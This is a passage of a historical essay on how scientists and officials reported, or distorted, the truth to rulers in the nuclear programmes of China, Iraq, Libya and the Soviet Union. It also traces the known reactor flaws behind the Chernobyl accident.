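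In 1958 the authorities expelled more than 9,000 herders, mostly Tibetans and Mongolians, to make room for the factory, and hundreds died on the way to their new homes. In 1963 Yin's superiors sent him to investigate but told him not to say whether anyone had done wrong. Local officials would not take his team to the herders' new settlements. He still wrote the report, but his colleagues made him delete a section that connected the events to the Great Leap. In the same period, Liu Jie could tell Zhou that the hydrogen bomb was years away. Zhou needed to know that, but he could get the bomb without knowing what had happened to the herders.

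### Did rules or Mao's rule decide the outcome?

Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that rulers slow their own nuclear projects when they undermine their scientists' professionalism. China looks like a counterexample. It built a bomb quickly even though it was largely a neo-patrimonial state, meaning that the ruler governed through personal power and favours, and rules and offices were weak.

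Hymans attributes this to a struggle inside the regime between Liu Shaoqi's faction, which wanted to govern through rules and offices, and Mao's, which wanted him to rule personally. The nuclear programme made exceptional progress when Liu's faction was stronger and ran into trouble when Mao's was. The two years between the Dongfeng-2's failure and its success fit this pattern well, since Mao had given up some control of daily government after the famine. Hymans also gives much of the credit to Nie, whom he calls a brilliant manager who protected his scientists from interference. In Hymans's account, Mao's enthusiasm for the bomb both helped and hurt the programme. Erickson gives an example of how it helped, which is that Mao supported continuing when officials debated whether the ruined economy could afford advanced weapons.

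Gaurav Kampani objects to this explanation in a published debate about the book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*). He points out that politicians interfered more in China's bomb project than in Saddam Hussein's, yet China's succeeded, which he credits to the professionalism of Chinese scientists. He also notes that development of China's submarine-launched missile, which suffered badly from Maoist interference, remained slow after Mao's death, even though institutions were stronger and foreign technology was easier to get.

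Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies that an exceptional person such as Nie can counteract. This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because he can attribute a success under Mao to Nie.

The history of the hydrogen bomb partly supports both men. The bomb exploded after Mao's faction had defeated Liu's, but Yu had his main idea in November 1965, and a deputy minister adopted it that December. Yu later said this quick decision had saved the project from delay by the Cultural Revolution. Even so, the physicists designed the full-size bomb in the first five months of 1967, while their ministry was splitting into factions.

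The submarine missile is weaker evidence than Kampani suggests, because a project this difficult would probably have been slow under any government. The missile needed solid fuel, and China had no foreign model to copy. Work on the two-stage design began in 1967, when the Cultural Revolution was already disrupting the ministry, and by 1977 the engineers had made no major breakthrough. The missile passed its final tests only in 1988.

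The Dongfeng-4, a two-stage missile, is a fairer comparison because it burned liquid fuel, which Chinese engineers already knew how to use. The government approved it in 1965, but the Cultural Revolution almost stopped the work, and the missile's first launch failed in 1969. According to Erickson, rapid progress began in 1975. Mao was still alive, but Deng had taken charge of the government that year and was putting experienced managers back in their posts.

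## Iraq's nuclear programme and the wider record of nuclear projects

In 1990 Saddam Hussein received a report on his secret nuclear programme that made a few grams of enriched uranium look like a few kilograms. A bomb would have needed about 18 kilograms. Imad Khadduri, one of the programme's scientists, found the report a year later while copying the files of the programme's head, Jafar Dhia Jafar. Khadduri told the Associated Press (2003) that the wording could easily have convinced a reader of the larger amount.

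Saddam cared a great deal about this programme. He headed Iraq's atomic energy commission from 1973 to 1979, according to *Nuclear*, a volume by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion.

### Jafar's separators

Jafar knew he could be punished for telling Saddam something unwelcome. In December 1979 the security police arrested his colleague Hussain al-Shahristani, and Jafar wrote to Saddam twice to ask for his release. The intelligence service detained Jafar the next month. He was still under house arrest in June 1981, when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. Saddam then released him to build a bomb. Hymans (2012) writes in *Botching the Bomb* that the attack stirred the scientists' national pride and that the work went well for a while.

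A uranium bomb needs material rich in uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Jafar's main method was electromagnetic separation, in which a machine fires charged uranium atoms (ions) through a magnetic field that bends their paths into curves. Uranium-235 is about 1.3 per cent lighter than the common uranium-238, so it follows a slightly tighter curve and lands in a different collector. The radius varies with the square root of the mass, so in Iraq's largest machines, which had a radius of 1.2 metres, the two curves differed in radius by less than 8 millimetres.

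The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and later published much of the technology. The main equipment was also not on export-control lists, and the machines had no fast-moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers (Albright, 1997, *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*).

Progress was slow. Jafar's team first separated uranium in January 1986. Their production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was meant to have 90 separators and make about 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. By January 1991 it had eight separators, which in their best month produced about 5 per cent of what their designers intended. By Iraq's own figures, Tarmiya and the Tuwaitha research centre together made some 1,300 grams of enriched uranium, nearly all of it enriched far too little for a bomb. It contained about 73 grams of uranium-235,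 while Iraq was aiming for 14 kilograms in its first batch.

The staff recorded these problems frankly. Albright, who took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, analysed monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized in Baghdad. The reports list short circuits, breakdowns and runs that ended before the machine had collected anything. The distortion therefore seems to have begun when the programme's leaders wrote to Saddam. The production figures also support Khadduri's memory that output was in grams rather than kilograms. This support is useful because in 2003 he was trying to show that Iraq had never been close to a bomb.

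Jafar's team may also have staged a success. In 1989 a small separator at Tuwaitha produced 7.3 grams of highly enriched uranium after its operators had adjusted it to favour purity over quantity. The separator never repeated this result. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who later left Iraq, told Albright that it was a trick to quiet criticism of Jafar. Hamza is a poor witness because he exaggerated his own role in the programme, but the production records fit his account.

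### Hussein Kamel's takeover

In 1985 the programme's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be, according to *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), which draws on archives and fieldwork. A promise this vague can't be a decisive test, because almost any result might count as keeping it.

By 1987 the scientists knew they would have no significant breakthrough to show. They shouted at one another about it, but nobody was willing to tell Saddam. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge.

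Kamel took control in stages. In April 1987 he formed a team to study how to build a weapon. In August a group under Mahdi Obeidi left Jafar's organisation to work directly for Kamel. The group had been trying to enrich uranium with filters, as the Soviet plant in the Urals did, but now turned to gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards. Jafar's organisation came under Kamel only in November 1988, according to the ISG.

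Construction records suggest that Kamel added centrifuges to Iraq's nuclear programme without closing down Jafar's electromagnetic work. In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build Tarmiya. It decided on a twin plant late that year and was still installing separators in 1990. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book on nuclear projects, says instead that Kamel abruptly overturned the electromagnetic programme in favour of centrifuges.

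Kamel set absurd deadlines. In 1987 he asked Obeidi how long the first centrifuge would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years, but he was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed the job, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. Because Obeidi had already halved his estimate out of fear, even a ruler who wanted a realistic schedule would not have heard one.

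Yet the centrifuge work improved under Kamel. He ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad, and in August 1988 German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad. By early 1991 Obeidi's group had one machine running on a test stand. Kamel also threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately delayed the work, but Braut-Hegghammer finds that he never carried out the threat.

### The crash programme of August 1990

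About two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, its leadership ordered a crash programme to build one bomb within six months. The uranium would come from reactor fuel that France and Russia had supplied under international safeguards. The fuel was already highly enriched, but the engineers planned to enrich some of it further with 50 linked centrifuges. They never got beyond the single centrifuge on the test stand, had trouble recovering uranium from the fuel, and had not finished designing the weapon.

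That autumn Kamel told Saddam that Iraq was about to have nuclear weapons. Saddam had put Kamel in charge after the scientists failed to deliver, but Kamel was misleading him too. The crash programme was several months behind schedule when American-led bombing stopped the work in January 1991. Albright judges that, even without the bombing, Iraq would have been unlikely to finish even a crude device before the summer or the end of that year.

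Specialists still disagree about how close the main programme was to a bomb. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds "gross inefficiencies" but places Iraq on the threshold of a nuclear capability by 1991. Albright, allowing for the delays he expected, dated the first 15 kilograms to between about 1993 and 1995.

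In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans argues that Iraq was nowhere near a breakthrough and that Saddam had all but given up on his scientists by the time he invaded Kuwait, since otherwise he would have waited for the bomb. But Saddam approved a crash programme two weeks after the invasion, which he would hardly have done if he had given up on them. He may instead have invaded when he did partly because he thought the scientists were further along than they were.

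### Weak institutions in Iraq and Libya

Braut-Hegghammer attributes these failures to how Saddam and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi held power. Both weakened formal state institutions to prevent challenges to their rule. This helped them stay in office, but it left them without organisations able to plan a complicated technical project or review its progress. Neither man knew any nuclear science, and their scientists passed on only selected information, so each could believe that a failing programme was going well. Both eventually recognised this problem and tried to solve it, with mixed results.

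In Iraq, competing agencies spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays. Saddam also had no early test to show whether the bomb worked. Jafar told inspectors that Iraq did not plan to explode a bomb until it had built a few, so Saddam would have to rely on written reports for years. With so little chance that problems would be exposed, even a mild penalty for honesty could keep the scientists quiet.

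Libya did much worse. Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s, in what he called a Cultural Revolution. His scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s and produced nothing. They often did not come to work, and the regime had too few scientists to dismiss them easily. It hired Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during a conflict between Egypt and Libya in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet-built research reactor.

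Libya later bought everything on offer from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. After Gaddafi abandoned the project in 2003, inspectors found much of this equipment still in its packing crates. Hymans cites this as an example of how badly run states waste foreign help. Braut-Hegghammer gives a more practical explanation for some of the unopened equipment: the technicians feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it. They may well have been right, and leaving it packed also meant that nobody had to report that the equipment didn't work.

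Libya's nuclear scientists skipped work and went on strike, so they were not paralysed by terror. Gaddafi's ignorance of what was going wrong seems to have come less from fear than from having few people competent enough to find out.

### Hymans's comparison

Hymans counts 17 "dedicated" nuclear weapons projects, in which the top political leaders clearly committed themselves to producing a bomb. Governments launched seven between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since 1970, only three had succeeded when he published these figures in 2012, and those three took about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's was unfinished.

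The early projects' better record is probably not a coincidence. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 projects, the chance that all seven early projects would succeed would be about 1 in 160. Most people would also expect the later projects to have done better, since nuclear knowledge and equipment had become much easier to obtain.

Hymans disputes the common explanation that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, caused the slowdown. He argues that the treaty's inspections and export controls were feeble until the early 1990s, well after the slowdown began. Inspectors did not know how large Iraq's programme was until the Gulf War. Lack of money does not explain the failures either, because the countries that failed were on average richer per head than those that succeeded.

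Hymans blames bad management. In his theory, a project runs well only if leaders give its scientists and engineers ample resources, let them control their own work, and win their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. In states with what the sociologist Max Weber called "legal-rational" institutions, rules and offices limit the ruler and deter him from meddling in technical decisions. In a neo-patrimonial state, nothing stops him, and his officials expect him to interfere.

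In Hymans's theory, the more a neo-patrimonial ruler wants the bomb, the more likely he is to interfere, and the less his scientists achieve. This contradicts the idea that a ruler will protect his engineers when he needs their work.

### How well does the theory hold up?

In McAllister and colleagues' roundtable on Hymans's book, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial when it built the bomb, yet ran the second most efficient project in history. The United States ran the most efficient one, although it scores below Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses.

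Hymans replies that states lie on a spectrum between the two types. In *Botching the Bomb* he also follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington in treating Soviet communism as a variation on the western European bureaucratic state. That description fits the Soviet Union of the 1970s better than Stalin's. Beria ran the Soviet bomb project with threats, short deadlines and rival teams, much the same methods that Hymans blames for ruining Iraq's. But Beria also had a stolen design and far more scientists, so bullying may do less harm to a project that is strong in other ways.

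Fuhrmann lists ten states that had neo-patrimonial tendencies according to the index. Combining his list with the outcomes of the 17 projects gives a rough test of the theory:

| Project launched | Neo-patrimonial tendencies | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | Succeeded: China, India | Succeeded: Britain, France, Israel, Soviet Union, United States |
| Since 1970 | Succeeded: North Korea, Pakistan. Failed: Brazil, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Yugoslavia. Unfinished: Iran | Succeeded: South Africa. Failed: South Korea |

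Four of the ten states on Fuhrmann's list of neo-patrimonial states succeeded, compared with six of the other seven, which supports Hymans. But every project launched before 1970 succeeded, whatever the state's institutions, and eight of the ten later ones were in neo-patrimonial states. It is therefore impossible to separate the effect of bad institutions from the effect of starting late using these figures. The classification is also doubtful. Fuhrmann calls the Soviet Union neo-patrimonial but leaves it off his list, and he includes India, which Hymans credits with strong legal-rational institutions. Hymans himself calls the index "very crude".

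North Korea has since done better than Hymans expected. He told The Diplomat (2012) that it had a "measly" nuclear capability, but in 2017 it tested a bomb several times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. This is consistent with his theory, which predicts only that neo-patrimonial states will usually take longer and fail more often.

Kampani's objections in the same roundtable are more damaging because they concern Iraq, which he considers Hymans's strongest case. Saddam left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar, who compartmentalized his staff's work and insisted on a device he preferred, a Penning ionization gauge, instead of following the proven American method. He also blames Iraq's lack of trained people and its weak industry. The Iraqi documents support part of this. They record unreliable ion sources and badly made components,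 and Tarmiya was short of trained staff.

Hymans answers that Saddam "always had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks", but that political control became suffocating only under Kamel. He also accepts Kampani's verdict that neo-patrimonialism is a "necessary but insufficient condition" for failure, and says this is what he was trying to prove. But neo-patrimonialism can't strictly be necessary if South Korea's project failed without it.

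The dates are a bigger problem for Hymans, because the scientists made their vague promise to Saddam in 1985, two years before Kamel arrived. They had a good deal of professional autonomy at the time, and they used some of it to keep Saddam from learning how little they had achieved. Autonomy does not by itself make scientists honest with the ruler, even if it may help them build a bomb.

Kampani also asks why Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons under the same ruler. Kamel managed both the centrifuge programme and Iraq's missile and conventional arms production, according to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Hymans welcomes the suggestion to compare technologies but does not explain the difference. Two likely reasons are that missiles are easier to build than nuclear bombs, and that Kamel could watch a missile fly or crash but could not tell by looking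 at a separator how much uranium-235 it had collected.

Kampani argues that a ruler's harder task is to judge his experts, because he lacks the knowledge to tell good advice from bad. In well-organised scientific communities, scientists solve this problem by checking one another's work, but a secret weapons programme cuts itself off from most of the people who could check its work. Hymans does not address this point in his reply, although his own research includes an example. After the Second World War, President Juan Perón of Argentina put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of his nuclear programme. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, and he realised his mistake only when the rest of the world ridiculed the claim.

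## Soviet warnings about nuclear technology that worked

The physicists who built the Soviet hydrogen bomb were among the first to warn Soviet leaders about what it could do. In March 1954, seven months after the successful test of Sakharov's "layer cake" bomb, Kurchatov and three colleagues drafted an article saying that nuclear war could end all life on Earth. Almost thirty years later, specialists from the same nuclear establishment found that a type of power reactor could gain power when its operators tried to shut it down. A reactor of this type exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

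### The 1954 article

Kurchatov's co-authors were Kikoin, who had once had to explain the failing enrichment plant to Beria; Abram Alikhanov, who had directed work on the first Soviet heavy-water reactor; and A. P. Vinogradov, the scientific director of the plant that turned plutonium into metal for bombs. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, helped with the writing and sent the draft to Khrushchev on 1 April. He sent copies to the premier, Georgy Malenkov, and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who had led the country with Khrushchev since Stalin's death. The bomb designer Smirnov and the historian Vladislav Zubok describe what followed in the Cold War International History Project Bulletin's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994).

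The article was ostensibly a reply to President Eisenhower, who had proposed in December 1953 that the nuclear powers pool some of their material for peaceful use. The physicists objected that a civilian power station also makes plutonium for bombs. But much of the article was about the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that one bomb could flatten every house within 10 to 15 kilometres and that defence was practically impossible. They warned that wind would spread radioactive dust around the world, and that about a hundred hydrogen bombs would make life impossible everywhere. They called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy.

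They could point to a recent American test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo. The bomb had exploded on 1 March with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), three times what its designers expected. Its fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

The physicists' figure of a hundred bombs was probably much too low. By 1980 nuclear tests had released 440 megatons into the atmosphere, according to von Hippel's *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022). That equals about 29 Bravo bombs, so a hundred would release only about three and a half times as much. A war would release it all in days instead of decades and would be a catastrophe, but it is hard to see how it would end all life. Khrushchev could not have tested the claim the way Beria had tested the first bomb, so he had to decide how far to trust the physicists.

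Malyshev suggested publishing the article under the names of other scientists who were well known abroad and did not work on weapons. One of the four he proposed was Joffe, who had lost his institute in 1950. The article never appeared. Smirnov and Zubok presume that Khrushchev, Molotov or both vetoed it.

### Malenkov's speech and retreat

Malenkov had already said something similar in public. In an election speech on 12 March 1954, he said that a war fought with modern weapons "would mean the end of world civilization". TIME's *The Cold War* reported that this was news to Russians, whose leaders had always told them that another war would destroy only capitalism.

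Smirnov and Zubok think that Kurchatov or Malyshev may have told Malenkov beforehand what the physicists wanted to say. Malenkov can't have read the finished draft before his speech, because it mentions a second American explosion, on 27 March. He may not have needed it, since news had broken the day before he spoke that the Bravo test had forced an unplanned evacuation.

At a Central Committee meeting in April, Malenkov's rivals attacked him for the speech. He then announced that the Soviet Union would crush any atomic attack with the same weapons, and that such a war would bring down capitalism. At another meeting, in January 1955, Khrushchev called the original remark "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die, and said they might as well hand out coffins. Malenkov lost the premiership the following month.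 The speech was partly a pretext, since the three men were already competing for Stalin's place.

Molotov objected to the physicists' warning about fallout on ideological grounds and offered no reason to think it was wrong. He argued that the warning would demoralise people, which might have been true even if the physicists were right.

Khrushchev soon adopted Malenkov's view. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955 his defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, agreed with Eisenhower about how destructive a nuclear war would be. In 1956 the party dropped its doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok infer that the physicists' warnings had persuaded the leadership. The warnings may have helped, but Zhukov also had his own experience of supervising an exercise in September 1954 in which an aircraft dropped a real atomic bomb and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle at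 the site.

Khrushchev also found the danger useful. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, Moscow reminded Britain and France that Soviet rockets could reach them.

The four scientists do not seem to have suffered for their article. Kurchatov remained scientific director of the nuclear project until his death in February 1960. A physicist could warn the leaders in a secret memorandum more safely than a leader could repeat the warning in public, because a rival could use the leader's public statement against him.

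### Sakharov's estimate of the victims of fallout

In 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov to write an article attacking American plans for a "clean" hydrogen bomb, which would leave less radioactive debris. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov treated the article as more than propaganda. His *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958) estimates how many people each test would eventually harm, even with a clean bomb.

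Any hydrogen bomb releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons per megaton. Nitrogen in the air captures them and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon with a half-life of more than 5,500 years. Plants absorb it, people eat the plants or the animals that fed on them, and some of the carbon-14 decays inside the human body.

Sakharov could calculate the dose from this carbon without tracking it through the oceans and forests. Cosmic rays also make carbon-14, at a steady and known rate, and scientists had measured how often it decays in a gram of ordinary carbon. He divided the decay rate by the production rate to find how many decays per gram each new atom would eventually cause. He then multiplied by the number of neutrons from the bomb and allowed for the amount of carbon in the body. This gave 0.00075 roentgens (an old unit of radiation) for each place in the world's population, shared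 among the people who would successively fill it over the next 8,000 years or so.

He assumed a future population of 30 billion. From research on mice, he estimated that each roentgen would cause a hereditary disease in one person in 10,000. He tripled this to include cancer and other illnesses. The number of victims per megaton is then

0.00075 × 30 billion × 0.0003 = 6,750

Sakharov rounded earlier in the calculation and got 6,600 victims per megaton. Shorter-lived fallout, mainly strontium and caesium, raised the total to about 10,000 per megaton. He estimated that all the tests so far added up to 50 megatons, which meant about 500,000 victims. Later accounts often describe the 6,600 as deaths, but his count includes hereditary diseases that do not always kill.

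The estimate depends on Sakharov's assumption that no dose of radiation is safe. Under that assumption, even a very small risk produces many victims when it is spread over billions of people, but nearly all of them would drop out of the estimate if small doses were harmless. Modern official risk estimates also assume that no dose is safe. Using them, von Hippel calculates that carbon-14 from all 440 megatons of atmospheric tests will seriously harm between 1.3 and 5.2 million people, while Sakharov's method gives about 3 million. The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov probably assumed too many people and too low a risk for each.

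Nobody will ever be able to distinguish these victims from the far larger number of people who would have fallen ill anyway. Sakharov thought this was central to the moral problem. "The crime cannot be punished", he wrote, because no one could prove that radiation had caused a particular death. A bomb designer could therefore keep quiet about fallout without any risk that an investigation would link him to a victim.

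### Khrushchev's two answers

Khrushchev approved of the warning in 1958. Kurchatov discussed it with him twice, and in June Khrushchev authorised publication of Sakharov's articles, including a popular version that Soviet magazines distributed abroad in several languages.

This warning was easy to accept because it embarrassed the Americans and Khrushchev had already announced, on 31 March, that the Soviet Union would stop testing. Smirnov and Zubok think the physicists may have influenced that decision too, which is plausible because Kurchatov had worried about nuclear war for years. But the articles came out after the announcement, so they cannot have caused it.

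In 1961 Khrushchev decided to resume nuclear testing, and Sakharov told him that the new tests were unnecessary. In Sakharov's account, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" and not the head of a government if he listened to people like Sakharov. Khrushchev added that scientists should design the weapons and let political leaders decide what to do with them.

That October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history, over the Arctic. By Sakharov's method, this one explosion would eventually harm about 500,000 people. Khrushchev knew of the estimate and had approved its publication himself, but according to von Hippel, he also believed that the tests were important for deterring an American attack.

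Sakharov had more success with his next suggestion. When talks on a test ban stalled over how to inspect suspected underground explosions, he urged the government to accept a ban on tests everywhere except underground. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis and worldwide protests over fallout had made both sides more willing to agree. The Soviet leadership also had to give up much less than under the 1961 proposal, since its designers could go on testing bombs underground.

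Sakharov worked at the weapons laboratory for 18 years. According to sakharov.space, a website about his life, the authorities declared him politically unreliable and removed him in July 1968. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 for his work on human rights and disarmament, and in 1980 the government banished him to the closed city of Gorky for almost seven years. The authorities punished him far more severely for his dissent on wider political questions than for his warnings about fallout, which had earned him only a scolding.

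### How an RBMK reactor could run away

The Soviet ministry that made nuclear weapons was also responsible for the design of a large power reactor called the RBMK, and the Kurchatov Institute was the reactor's scientific manager. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* notes that the Soviet Union exported another type of reactor but built RBMKs only on its own territory. The fullest technical account of the RBMK's flaws is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the advisory group that wrote it. It includes a report that a commission of Soviet specialists completed for the nuclear regulator in 1991.

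A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms, and a neutron is much more likely to split an atom if something slows it down first. In an RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons, while water flows through pipes in the graphite and carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons.

If the water boils into steam, or leaks out, it absorbs fewer neutrons. The graphite still slows the rest, so the chain reaction speeds up. The extra heat makes more steam, which speeds up the reaction again. Physicists call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. In most Western power reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, so the reaction slows down when the water is lost.

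The size of the effect depended on the fuel. A new RBMK contained extra neutron absorbers, and losing its water would have slowed the reaction. As the fuel aged, the operators removed the absorbers to get more energy from each load. Losing all the water would then have strengthened the reaction by four or five times the amount that makes it uncontrollable. Below that amount, the reaction can't grow without a small share of neutrons that appear seconds late, but above it the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply within a second.

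The control rods had a separate flaw. Operators lowered the rods, which contained neutron-absorbing material, into the core to slow the reaction. Most rods also had a graphite section about 4.5 metres long hanging underneath, to keep water out of the channel when the rod was raised. This made the rod more effective when it came back down. But the core was 7 metres high, so when the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle with 1.25 metres of water at each end.

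When an operator pressed the emergency button, the absorber rod and the graphite moved down together. The absorber slowed the reaction at the top of the core, but the graphite sped it up at the bottom by pushing out water, which had been absorbing more neutrons than graphite does. The rods moved at only 0.4 metres a second and took 18 seconds to go all the way in, so the graphite took about three seconds to reach the bottom and the absorber took much longer.

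This did little harm if plenty of rods were already partly lowered. Operators measured their reserve of control as an equivalent number of rods, and their instructions set the minimum at 15. INSAG-7 reports calculations made after the accident, which found that the emergency button slowed the reaction strongly with about 30 rods in reserve. With 15, it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds, and with seven, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

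### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at the oldest RBMK, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials attributed it to a manufacturing defect. But in May 1976 the ministry set up a commission that asked for new studies of whether the emergency system was fast enough to cope with a sudden increase in steam. The Kurchatov Institute wanted a second, faster shutdown system. The ministry changed the fuel and added automatic controls to make the reactor steadier, but the RBMKs got a faster shutdown system only after Chernobyl.

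In 1977 the RBMK's chief designer proposed that short rods should enter the core from below whenever someone pressed the emergency button. This would have put absorbers where the reaction could speed up. Most RBMKs, including the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, never got the change. In a 1980 study, the design institute listed several conditions that made the RBMK less stable, including old fuel and a small reserve of control rods.

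In late 1983, physicists measured the control-rod effect directly while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other at Chernobyl, where the fourth reactor exploded two and a half years later. According to the 1991 commission, the Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect was dangerous and wrote that further analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting the number of rods that operators could fully raise.

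The chief designer passed the news on to the other RBMK stations. He said the design would change, and recommended that operators never raise more than 150 of the 211 rods all the way. But no one added this limit to the operating instructions or altered the rods. The commission also thought the recommendation was poor, since an operator could have followed it with as few as three to five rods in reserve.

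The people who knew most were therefore in the design institute, the Kurchatov Institute and the ministries. The power stations had received some of the information in 1983, but it did not reach the control-room staff in a form they could use. Chernobyl's operators did not know what had really happened at Leningrad. They knew the rule about keeping 15 rods in reserve, but they thought it was only there to help them keep the power even across the core. Nobody had told them that the emergency button might not work if too few rods were in reserve.

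They also had no easy way to follow the rule. The instrument that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk, and it took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operating manual did not list the reserve among the important measurements.

Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry that designed the reactor. A stronger regulator might have forced the designers to act. State rules required the designers to list every way a power station broke the safety standards. The safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed no violations, although the 1991 commission found that the design broke many of the standards.

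### The night of 26 April 1986

The operators at Chernobyl planned to test whether a slowing turbine could briefly keep the cooling pumps running after a power cut. The grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, so they started about nine hours late.

At 00:28 the reactor's power fell almost to zero, and investigators never fully established why. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the operators had to raise more rods to restore power. They reached 200 megawatts of heat instead of the 700 they had planned for the test, but decided to go ahead. A calculation after the accident put their reserve at eight rods.

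The test began at 01:23:04, and for more than half a minute nothing went wrong. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button, and the commission could not find out why. Three seconds later alarms signalled that the power was rising too fast. In one reconstruction, it rose about thirtyfold in less than seven seconds. Fuel channels burst, and the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne lid.

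Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within a few weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The industry group also cites a United Nations finding that radiation caused some 5,000 cases of thyroid cancer, 15 of them fatal.

INSAG-7 does not say for certain that the rods set off the explosion. The cooling pumps were slowing down at the time, and the extra steam may have added to the surge. The advisory group thought the exact trigger mattered less than how long people had known about the flaw, and it called the failure to correct the flaw "reprehensible".

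### How INSAG-7 revised the blame

In August 1986 Soviet scientists told a conference in Vienna that the Chernobyl accident had required an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the operators. They did not mention the control-rod flaw. The IAEA's advisory group largely accepted this account in its first report, INSAG-1. According to Nuclear Engineering International, so did spokesmen for nuclear power in the West, who were trying to convince an anxious public that such an accident could not happen there.

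On 1 May 1986, five days after the Chernobyl accident, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, told the institute's director, Alexandrov, that the design of the reactor core was to blame, not the operators. On 9 May Volkov wrote to the country's leaders with the same explanation. In June Alexandrov chaired two meetings of a scientific council that reviewed the accident. According to the 1991 commission, the council paid too little attention to calculations that supported Volkov's conclusion and blamed the accident entirely on staff mistakes.

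Soviet experts first acknowledged the control-rod effect abroad in 1987, after Western analysts had worked out that something like it must have happened. INSAG-7 withdrew several of the original accusations:

- INSAG-1 had said that the rules banned running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts. No such rule existed in 1986.
- The operators had switched off the emergency cooling system, but the chief engineer had approved this, and it did not affect the accident.
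- They had blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. The procedures allowed this, and an earlier shutdown might simply have destroyed the reactor earlier.

INSAG-7 still held the operators partly responsible. They had run the reactor with too few rods in reserve, and they had changed the test plan on the spot when they could not reach the right power. But they had no way of knowing how dangerous this was.

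Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test, received a ten-year prison sentence and served about three. He thought the revision still did not go far enough. In Nuclear Engineering International, he disputed its claim that the high flow of cooling water had helped make the reactor unstable, and said he had pointed out the mistake to the head of the IAEA in 1987. He had an obvious reason to defend himself. The 1991 commission worked for the regulator, so it also had a reason to blame the designers, but it described the regulators as "just as lax".

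### The repairs

Less than six weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, the authorities announced changes to every RBMK. Engineers put 30 extra absorbers in each core, and later 80 or more, so that losing water would speed up the reaction less. The minimum reserve of control rods doubled to 30. Operators could no longer pull any rod completely out of the core, so each one would start to slow the reaction as soon as it moved back in.

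Slower improvements followed. New rods left no column of water at the bottom and took 12 seconds to go in instead of 18. A separate emergency system added 24 rods that could enter the core in less than 2.5 seconds. The stations switched to richer fuel, which made up for the neutrons lost to the extra absorbers. New rules banned steady operation below 700 megawatts.

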